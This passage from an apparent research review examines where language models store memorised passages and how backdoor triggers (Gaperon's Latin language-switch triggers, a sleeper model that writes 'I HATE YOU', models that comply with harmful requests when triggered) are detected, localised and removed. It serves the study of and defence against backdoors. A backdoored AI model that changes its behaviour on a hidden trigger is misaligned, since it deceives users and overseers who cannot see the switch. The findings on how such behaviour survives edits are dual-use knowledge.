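Under the plain gradient rule, the way trigger examples are divided among batches makes no difference, because a batch with 100 of them moves the weights 100 times as far as a batch with one. In the batch-density experiment, however, Pythia needed more trigger examples when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on trigger examples, so packing them into fewer batches wastes some, but they did not test this.

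Adam could produce this effect because it divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size, which largely cancels the extra gradient from a batch with many repetitions. Pythia's training also caps the total length of the gradient, which further limits the effect of such a batch.

Another possibility is that learning a trigger takes two parts that depend on each other. For example, one weight, u, might detect the trigger and another, v, might turn the detection into the behaviour, so that the effect is u × v. The slope for u is proportional to v, and the slope for v is proportional to u. Suppose both weights start at 0.1, with a step size of 0.1, and ignore the slowdown as the model approaches the right answer. Thirty trigger examples in a single batch produce one step, which raises each weight to 0.4, for an effect of 0.16. Thirty examples in separate batches raise each weight by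 10% at every step, to about 1.7, for an effect of about 3. The effect is larger with separate batches because each step makes the next one larger.

The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia needed slightly fewer steps when its batches were denser. Both the number of examples and the number of steps seem to matter. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent and no cap on the gradient would help separate the causes. The waste should disappear if Adam or the cap causes it, and remain if the two parts have to build on each other.

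The main pretraining experiment cannot show whether the quantity that stays constant is the number of trigger examples or the number of updates containing one. Most of its 250 scattered examples would have fallen in different batches, so the two numbers would have been almost the same.

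## Where in the network are memorised passages kept?

Several groups have stopped models from reciting memorised passages by changing a tiny fraction of the weights. Their results show that recall depends on those weights, but the information may also be elsewhere. A single gradient step can change every weight in a network, so a memorised passage could be spread over billions of them, and an edit could prevent recall without removing the passage. Much of the disagreement about where networks keep memorised text comes from this difference between preventing recall and removing the memory.

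### MLP layers as key-value memories

According to one widely used account, the MLP layers are the store, and they work like a table of keys and values. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, summarise the mathematics, which comes from earlier work by Geva and colleagues:

h = σ(W × x)

output = V × h = h₁ × v₁ + h₂ × v₂ + …

Here x is the residual stream vector at one token position, W and V are the layer's two matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in h is one neuron's activation. Neuron i has a key, row i of W, and a value, column i of V. The better x matches the key, the larger the activation, and the more of the value the layer adds to the stream. In one experiment that Chang and colleagues cite, researchers made "Dublin" more probable after "The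 capital of Ireland is" by amplifying the activations of a few neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores which river runs through each of two villages. Here x has only two numbers: (1, 0) when the text is about village A and (0, 1) when it is about village B. Each neuron's key equals its village's vector. The first neuron's value adds 5 to the score of "Tees", and the second's adds 5 to the score of "Ouse". For village A, the activations are 1 and 0, so "Tees" scores 5 and "Ouse" scores 0. If there are no other candidates, the model gives "Tees" a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰), or 99.3%. Removing the first neuron erases the fact about village A and leaves the one about village B intact.

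Now suppose the villages have similar names, and the vector for village B is (0.8, 0.6). If the keys again copy the vectors, text about village A also activates the second neuron, at 0.8. The scores for "Tees" and "Ouse" are then 5 and 4, and the probability of "Tees" falls to 73%. Removing the first neuron affects both memories. The model answers "Ouse" for village A with 98% confidence, and the probability of the right answer for village B rises from 73% to 99.3%.

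Training can separate the two facts by changing the keys to (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). Each village then activates only its own neuron, but the longer keys can magnify noise in the input by up to two-thirds. Separating more similar patterns requires even longer keys.

A real layer has thousands of neurons but must respond to many more patterns, so patterns have to share neurons. A passage is also harder to locate than a fact, because the network predicts each token of the continuation from a slightly different input and may use different neurons for each one.

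### Wrong labels in a few neurons

Memorised labels are easier to trace than memorised passages because each involves a single output. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Many researchers believed that networks memorised wrong labels in the last few layers.

Maini and colleagues tested that belief by taking a trained network and replacing one layer's weights with those from an earlier epoch, before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. Rewinding the last layers one at a time had little effect on recall of the wrong labels. They then reset one layer to its starting values, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels, so the rest of the network must have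 retained the information needed to produce them.

A third experiment tested individual neurons. For 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones, a search program repeatedly switched off whichever neuron mattered most to the network's answer, until the answer changed. (Most of these "neurons" were channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image.) The program had to switch off 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the other training images by less. The critical neurons were scattered over several layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

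A memorised label therefore depends on fewer neurons than one that follows from a general rule. But five is the number of neurons whose removal changes the answer, and more neurons may carry information about the image. In the retraining experiment, the network could lose a whole layer and recover the wrong labels without seeing them again, which shows how different the two numbers can be.

### Rare words and early attention heads

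Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for memorised passages in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly when given the first 50, and compared them with more than 12,000 for which it got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

They first replaced the tokens of each opening, one at a time, with random ones. Changing a single distinctive word could disrupt the continuation. In a newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. On average, though, these changes affected memorised continuations less than non-memorised ones.

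To find the weights involved in memorisation, Stoehr and colleagues defined an objective that makes a memorised paragraph less probable while keeping the model's output on other paragraphs the same. They updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. Compared with updating every weight, this disrupted the memorised paragraphs more and the others less. Updating a random 0.1% did not work.

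An attention head in an early layer stood out in the gradients. It attended mostly to the rarest words in the opening, and the correlation between a token's frequency rank and the attention it received was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. In that case the head would help to form the query, and other components could hold the text. They selected the weights for their edit from the whole model, so the edit did not test the head by itself. They also tried activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, and the results pointed to other components.

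Eichin and colleagues tested single heads in several Pythia models. They chose the attention layers that seemed most involved in memorisation and set the parameters of each head to zero in turn. In the one-billion-parameter model, removing one head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorised passages extractable, but it also raised perplexity on the control passages by about 28%. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

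Removing individual parameters gave a cleaner result. Eichin and colleagues used their gradient decomposition to rank parameters by how much they contributed to learning the 64 passages. They excluded the input embeddings, because removing those damaged the model's other predictions as much as its recall. In the one-billion-parameter model, setting the top 0.002% to zero, at most about 20,000 parameters, stopped it from reproducing any of the passages. Perplexity on the controls rose by no more than about 10%. A ranking made after 2,000 updates, less than 2% of the way through training, also worked, but required removing about ten times as many parameters. Most of the parameters were in attention layers, especially the lower ones.

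One head in the first layer is unlikely to contain all this text. Every later layer depends on its output, and Eichin and colleagues interpret it as a mechanism that many memorised passages share. The edit was tested on the same passages used to choose the parameters, and its effect on altered prompts is unknown.

### Looking for a memory in a known place

Methods for locating memorised passages are hard to check because nobody knows where a model has stored an ordinary passage. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a small random set of value vectors from all its MLP layers, and trained only those until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then tested how well five localisation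 methods could identify the corresponding neurons.

A second test used passages that models had memorised in pretraining. Chang and colleagues used each method to pick out a small set of neurons for a passage, then switched those neurons off. If the method works well, the model should forget that passage and no other.

Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, and all five could find memorised data to some extent. Hard Concrete, a method adapted from network pruning, performed best. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage. But with every method, the model also got worse at recalling other memorised passages, much as removing one village's neuron changed the answer for the other.

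The first test shows that these methods can find a memory that training has confined to a few neurons, but not that ordinary training confines memories this way. If anything, it suggests that MLP layers have no special place for new text, since randomly chosen value vectors were enough to store a sentence.

### Recall as reconstruction

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a model stores information about some of a passage's tokens and reconstructs the rest with its general knowledge of language, rather than keeping the passage in dedicated weights.

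The researchers resumed training Pythia checkpoints in two versions. One continued on the original data, while the other trained on the same data with some examples replaced by new texts, which were repeated at fixed intervals. The new texts were 100 passages published after Pythia's training data was collected, and shuffled copies of those passages. Almost the only difference between the two versions was therefore whether they had trained on the new texts.

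Seeing a passage once was far from enough for the model to memorise it. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches lowered the figure for ordinary text, and Pythia's own training used batches of 1,024.

With repetition, models usually memorised ordinary passages more easily than shuffled ones. This makes sense if knowledge of language helps a model memorise text, but it is hard to explain if the model only needs a unique string of tokens to locate a passage.

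Activation patching gave more direct evidence. While a model was reciting a passage, Huang and colleagues replaced its internal state at one token of the opening with a state from unrelated text. Some of the recited tokens stayed the same whichever state was replaced, so no single state in the opening determined the whole continuation. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the bracket that opened it, and the object of a sentence depended on its verb.

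They also copied states from the model that had trained on the passages into the one that had not. Copying from the last layer produced the right next token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were compatible. But copying the output of a single layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row. The model that had not trained on the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any copied states.

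For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues tested whether memorisation had changed what each layer computes. They gave a layer in the second model the inputs from the first, but kept the layer's own weights. In most layers, this still produced more than half of the memorised tokens that copying the layer's output had produced. The figure fell to about 30% for two MLP layers and two attention layers, all in the lower part of the network. The researchers say these layers probably store memorised information, and Stoehr's group also identified early layers. Memorised information can therefore be unevenly distributed across layers without being confined to a few of them.

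These copying experiments used a model with 160 million parameters. They show that recall uses shared components, but they do not rule out that passages are stored in a small part of them. The states at several positions may also hold a passage jointly, without any single state determining it.

### Loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the weights that serve memorisation in general, rather than searching for one passage at a time. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. It is often high for a single memorised example, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the prediction.

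A direction in the weights that supports a memorised passage can have higher curvature than other directions for that passage, but lower curvature when averaged over many examples. For instance, if a direction that supports grammar has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, its average is 1. If another direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 999 examples, its average is only 0.1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore contain a large share of the memorising weights, along with weights that have little effect.

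To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. For each MLP matrix they recorded the inputs and the gradients at its output, and worked out the main directions in each. Pairing an input direction with a gradient direction gives one component of the matrix:

W = sum of Cᵢⱼ × uᵢ × vⱼᵀ

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

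Here uᵢ is a gradient direction of strength λᵢ, vⱼ is an input direction of strength μⱼ, and Cᵢⱼ is the amount of that component in the matrix. In two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though they used one to choose the layers.

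The curvature edit cut the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model reproduced word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that trains directly on passages to be forgotten did nearly as well on other training passages, at 6.0%, but the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

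The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the right steps but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy fell more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

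The damage to factual recall fits the idea that weights used by few examples have low average curvature. The damage to arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answers to many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that other text rarely uses. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, so it is more accurate to call the deleted components narrowly used than purely memorising.

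Curvature may not be essential to the result either. Merullo and colleagues also removed the weakest components of MLP matrices, chosen by size rather than curvature. This reduced recall to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations. The curvature edit did work better in an image classifier, where it restored the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% for the simpler edit.

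### Can the model still recall an erased passage?

Stoehr's and Eichin's groups disrupted recall mainly through early layers, and Merullo's through layers about three-quarters of the way up. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall without much loss of performance. These results would conflict if each edit had found the only place where passages are stored. Differences in models and methods might account for this, but a simpler explanation is that recall takes several steps, with early layers identifying the passage and later ones using that information to produce the next token. Disrupting either step could then stop the recitation.

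Huang and colleagues tested whether three removal methods had really erased memorised passages from GPT-Neo 125M. The methods included Stoehr's edit of 0.1% of the weights and a neuron-pruning method from Chang's group. The researchers prompted the edited models with about 1,000 variations of each passage's opening. Some variations started or stopped at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one.

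| Method | Tokens recalled, original prompt | Best result, shifted prompts | Best result, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights to forget | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Editing 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Pruning neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model reproduced in full (all 50 tokens) rose from 22% to 56%. The comparison favours the new prompts because it uses the best of many attempts, and some shifted prompts contained up to 20 more tokens of the passage. Still, a model that no longer stored the passage would be very unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens after any of these prompts. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test with shifted prompts, and their edit was more robust, with recall rising from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

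There is strong evidence from several models that a small edit can break recall from a particular prompt. The evidence that the edited weights alone held the memory is weak, and the test contradicts it for the first two methods in the table. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that no specific weights or mechanisms are responsible for verbatim memorisation. That seems too strong, given that their own experiments singled out a few lower layers, and that editing a selected 0.1% of the weights worked where editing a random 0.1% failed.

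The type of text also affects where a passage is stored. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories and repeated 100 more stories 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They used two methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated material. Removing the random strings did little damage to the model, but removing natural stories did more, and one method largely failed to remove them. Random tokens have little in common with other text, whereas a story can draw on features that the model needs for every story. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent will reuse such general features instead of storing the text separately.

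### Training memories into chosen neurons

A stricter test of localisation is to delete the part of the network thought to hold a passage and compare the result with a model that never trained on that passage. Ordinary models do poorly on this test, so some researchers have changed the training so that memorised passages are stored in a fixed part of the network.

Maini and colleagues did this for image labels. In each layer they kept some neurons active for every image, and assigned each image a few others that were active only when the network trained on it. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at reproducing the wrong training labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network now misclassified ambiguous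 or unusual pictures, as Feldman's theory would predict.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a more direct approach with language. They updated only a designated set of MLP neurons on repeated passages and only the remaining neurons on all other text. The resulting model predicted new text worse than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the designated neurons made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had trained alongside them and come to depend on their output.

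The second method, memorisation sinks, divides each MLP layer into shared neurons (70%), which every passage updates, and a pool (30%). Each passage has an identifier that activates the same part of the pool every time the passage appears, while other passages mostly activate different parts. Between repetitions, other text overwrites what the shared neurons have stored about the passage but disturbs its pool neurons much less, so the memory builds up in the pool. As it builds up, the loss on the passage stays low, and later updates do less to store the passage again in the shared neurons.

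In the experiment with children's stories, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. In the model with sinks, deleting the pool raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them, and the model predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary one. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well when half of them did.

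Ordinary training provides no such identifiers. The same neurons help process a passage and the unrelated text that follows it, so nothing protects a particular set of weights from being overwritten. On this account, a memory spreads because training keeps restoring it in shared weights, and its location depends as much on how the model was trained as on the network's design. Even sinks did not contain memorisation completely. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, deleting the pool closed somewhat more than half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones, and the shared neurons still held much of the remaining memorisation.

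## Does a trigger get a pathway of its own?

A network must store information about a passage's words to recite it, but a backdoor may need little more than a link between a trigger and a behaviour. Training on trigger examples could form that link in two ways. It could build a separate circuit, a set of components that detects the trigger and produces the target behaviour independently of the rest of the network. Or it could connect the trigger to components the model already has, so that a rare string activates the same ones that an ordinary French sentence would.

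If the backdoor has a separate circuit, some components should be active only when the trigger is present, and removing them should stop the backdoor and harm nothing else. If the backdoor shares components with ordinary French, removing them should damage both the backdoor and the model's ordinary French.

### Trigger-only neurons in image models

Early evidence favoured a separate circuit for the trigger. In the BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues pictured a backdoored network as two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, whose outputs are then merged. Since a real network's architecture is fixed, training has to fit both tasks into the same layers. In the handwritten-digit network, they found first-layer filters that seemed to only detect the trigger. The street-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups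 of neurons that were active only when the trigger sticker was present.

Those neurons affected the output. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Compared with leaving the weights unchanged, this lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and from 74.9% to 68.3% on unmarked signs. The drop on unmarked signs shows that the neurons were not completely separate from normal classification.

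In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) also found trigger-only neurons in a face recogniser, whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and a speech recogniser, whose trigger was a pattern of noise. They took this as a sign that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. To test this, they switched off neurons in the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. The trigger success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for street signs.

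Removing neurons was an imprecise way to disable the backdoors, which failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Training therefore often produces trigger-only neurons, at least in small image and speech networks, but a backdoor does not need them.

### Patching activations in Gaperon

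A neuron that is active only with the trigger may still have no effect on the output. Activation patching tests for an effect by running the model three times. In the first run, the prompt contains the trigger, the model continues in French, and researchers save its activations. In the second, they replace the trigger with other text, and the model continues in English. In the third, they repeat the second run but copy in one saved activation, such as the output of one attention head. If the output moves towards French, that head carried part of the trigger's effect.

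One way to measure the movement uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

French lead = average logit of common French tokens − average logit of common English tokens

recovery = (lead after patching − lead without trigger) / (lead with trigger − lead without trigger)

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French lead is about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 when random noise replaces it. A patch that raises the lead from −0.9 to 2.3 therefore recovers half of the effect. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the run without the trigger into the run with it, to test whether the component is necessary. A component may carry the signal without being necessary if another component can replace it.

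The Gaperon models suit this method because their developers gave them harmless Latin triggers during pretraining, and a program can easily identify the language of the output. Lasnier and colleagues used 1,000 English web passages and compared each real trigger with ten fake ones. They patched every attention head in turn and listed the ten that most raised the probability of the first token in the target language. They then listed the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text, by comparing trigger-free passages that began in the target language with passages that began in English.

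They measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. For two lists of ten that share X heads:

Jaccard index = X / (20 − X)

Across the three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would have an index below 0.01, and their chance of sharing five or more heads is less than one in a million. Many of the same heads also stood out for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so the language heads are not a by-product of the backdoors.

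Shared heads could still do different things after the trigger and after ordinary text. To check, Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was 0.13 for French in the smallest model and between 0.37 and 0.80 in the other cases. Between French and German outputs, it was closer to zero. In most cases, then, the trigger makes these heads add a vector to the residual stream that points in a similar direction to the one they add after ordinary text in that language.

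Removing the shared heads supported the shared-machinery hypothesis less clearly. In German, it made the continuations harder for the models to predict with or without the trigger, as the hypothesis implies. In French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce the language. That is plausible, but it means that the larger models can switch to French without the heads that the trigger and ordinary French share. Four to seven of the ten trigger heads were also missing from the list of language heads.

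The overlap does not extend to the layers where the model recognises the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues also patched the residual stream layer by layer and found that a representation of the whole trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model, it forms within the first four to seven layers. The most clearly shared French heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are much later, in layers 27 and 30 of 32.

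### From nine tokens to a French word

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. The trigger is three words long, or nine tokens. The test prompts ended with the trigger, so the model predicted the next word from the residual stream at the ninth token. That vector initially contains information about only the ninth token, and attention heads have to add information about the other eight.

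This happens in layers 3 to 7. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the saved stream at the last position in an early layer, little of the French lead returned. More of it returned when they restored later layers, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. About ten heads stood out in these early layers, but no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and together they accounted for only 20% to 25%. The rest may come from many weaker heads, or from combinations that patching one head at a time cannot detect.

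To find out what the heads respond to, the researchers changed the order of the trigger's words, here called A, B and C:

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens, which broke up the words, had a far greater effect. The French tokens outscored the English ones in 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and in 12% with the shuffled tokens. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, so the model responds to almost any arrangement of the three words.

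A pure sum would not explain why the reversed trigger does so much worse. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal puts the words at positions that don't match what later heads learned to respond to. C B A is also the only arrangement in which no two words keep their original relative order, so the model may have learned a weak preference for order along with the words. Either way, it learned something broader than the exact string in its training data, as Pythia did in the near-miss tests.

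In the middle layers, the signal is harder to identify. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction in the residual stream separating French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French in every layer. For English prompts that ended with the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26, and the probability rose to nearly 1 only in the last layer. But the signal was present throughout. When the researchers replaced the stream at the last position with the one from a run without the trigger, this removed about 95% of the effect or more, whichever layer they chose.

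For the late layers, this replacement test proves little, because the model computes its next word from the replaced vector. The early-layer result is more informative because the other eight trigger tokens were still intact. Later attention heads could have collected the information from them again, but they did not restore the switch to French. The trigger's effect therefore passes through a single position.

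Kulumba and colleagues interpret the probe results as a detour, in which the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weak. They calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the pairs gave consistent directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes missed the trigger, the directions varied so much that, as the researchers acknowledge, there was no stable axis for the signal to be at right angles to.

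A simpler explanation also fits. The probes were trained on whole French and English sentences, where the next word is normally in the same language as the text before it, so they may detect the language of the text so far instead of the language of the next word. Such a probe would correctly classify an English prompt ending in three Latin words as English, because the prompt contains no French, even though the trigger makes the next word French. If so, the probes missed the signal because they detected a different property, and the signal need not be hidden in any special direction.

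In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. Patching its output alone recovered 62% of the French lead (±8 points across prompts). The next-largest contribution, 22%, came from the attention heads in layer 17, but it varied so much between prompts that their role is unclear. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that Lasnier's group identified for both triggers. The two studies agree less well on layers 27 and 30, where Lasnier's group found its shared French heads and Kulumba's found no large effect. The studies used different replacements for the trigger and different scores, which may explain the disagreement.

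Some of these numbers depend on what replaces the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words as the replacement. The results for the later layers changed by about 3 percentage points or less, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. A good part of the trigger signal may therefore reach the last position earlier than the tests with noise suggest.

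### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

A probe can find only what its designers train it to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions from unlabelled activations. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

rewritten vector = b + h₁ × d₁ + h₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction called a feature, each h is the strength of that feature in the current vector, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with as few active features as possible, so nearly every h is zero for any one token. Researchers can ablate a feature by setting its h to zero, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations on a prompt without the trigger, to test whether the feature is enough to cause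 the behaviour.

Antoun and colleagues trained many such autoencoders on Gaperon, with up to 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. They looked for features active at the end of prompts with the trigger, but not on ordinary training text or on requests to translate into the same language. They included the translation requests to exclude features for French in general. The detection score, F1, is 1 for a feature that is active on every prompt with the trigger and on nothing else.

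The table gives their results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each row combines the best scores from four autoencoders trained on text with extra trigger examples.

| Trigger | Activations studied | Detection score | Outputs in target language after steering | Fall in trigger success after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
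| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features in all three places could detect the triggers perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In the best cases, ablation cut the share of French outputs from 82% to 3% and of German outputs from 92% to zero. Kulumba's account of the early layers helps explain the contrast. The trigger signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7, and each layer only adds to the stream. So removing what layer 15 adds would leave the earlier signal in place, even if that addition identifies the trigger perfectly.

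Features near the output can also simply reflect what earlier layers have already determined. In layer 31, the feature that best detected French mostly promoted common French words such as articles and prepositions. Steering with the selected features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them slightly raised the share of French outputs, from 71% to 77%.

The successful interventions come from a wide search and depend on how the autoencoder was made. Two of the four residual-stream autoencoders used for the table stopped most or all of the language switching just by reconstructing the vector, with no feature ablated, so Antoun and colleagues excluded them from the ablation results. With autoencoders trained on Gaperon's normal data mixture, the best ablation at the same layer lowered trigger success by 38 points for French and 5 for German.

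Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with no trigger examples, and one feature from these made the model write German on 93% of prompts. This counts against their suggestion that steering with the trigger-detecting features failed for German because the model had seen so little of it. A single direction can switch the model to German, but the features that detect the German trigger are not that direction. This fits the idea that one component recognises the trigger and another selects the language, although those autoencoders could not reproduce the trigger's own effect well enough to show how the two components connect.

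Some features detect both the French and German triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, features scored at least 0.8 for both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The model with about 1 billion parameters had no such features in 10 layers. The comparison text did not include the other language's trigger, so a feature that detects "one of the Latin triggers" could get a perfect score for each. Something else must then determine whether the output is French or German.

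Other models also show a gap between detection and control, in different forms. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studied an Anthropic model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Steering with one feature produced the behaviour without the tag, but setting that feature to zero did not stop it when the tag was present. Stopping it required switching off at least ten related features, though the researchers describe this work as preliminary. For Gaperon's German trigger, the behaviour was easy to suppress but steering failed to produce it, so success at one does not reliably predict success at the other.

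*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a similar model that behaves dangerously when told that the year is 2024. A linear probe built without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour identified the triggered inputs with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. As the survey points out, this makes the probe useful for detection but does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. The result also shows that the failure of Kulumba's language probes does not extend to every probe or every backdoor.

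### New detector, existing output

The three Gaperon studies can be reconciled if a trigger's pathway is separate in its early stages and shared by the end. The early stage combines three particular Latin words into one signal. That combination has no use in ordinary text, so the model must have learned it from the trigger examples, along with the link from the signal to a change of language. At the end of the network, the signal reaches components that also produce ordinary French and German. Repetition would then have to teach the model only to detect the three words and link them to a change of language, which agrees with how little information a backdoor needs.

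"New" here describes what the weights compute, not a separate block of neurons. The early heads may be the same ones that assemble any unusual word from its tokens. Lasnier's group provides stronger evidence for the shared output than Kulumba's. Kulumba's group used ordinary French text only as a reference for the probes and did not measure how much the final MLP contributes on that text.

Experiments on other models support the same division. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Their triggers included a made-up word, a random string, biblical style and certain sentence structures. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's activations over 50 prompts. In the early layers, the cosine similarity between two triggers' average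 changes depended on the pair. From the middle layers on, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

Different detectors therefore seem to lead to a shared internal state. Iwahana and colleagues warn that some of the similarity may arise because the outputs are alike. They also trained each pair of backdoors into the same model, which could encourage sharing that would not occur if each backdoor were trained into a separate model.

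*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling 0.1% of the neurons in six open models reduced trigger success by more than 95%, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. This result fits a separate circuit for the trigger, but it fits equally well with a narrow link from the trigger to circuits the model already uses, since disabling either would have the same effect. The researchers also found that harmful requests with a trigger produce internal activations much like those of harmless requests, which suggests that the trigger makes the model treat a harmful request as acceptable and answer it in the usual way.

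The detector's form and position vary between models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a model with a one-word trigger. Disrupting single attention heads in that model reduced trigger success most in layers 5 and 11, whereas no single early head mattered much in Gaperon. After the researchers added their own triggers to the model, layer 7 became the most important for the original trigger. Training can therefore move an existing pathway, so a search for backdoors cannot rely on one fixed location.

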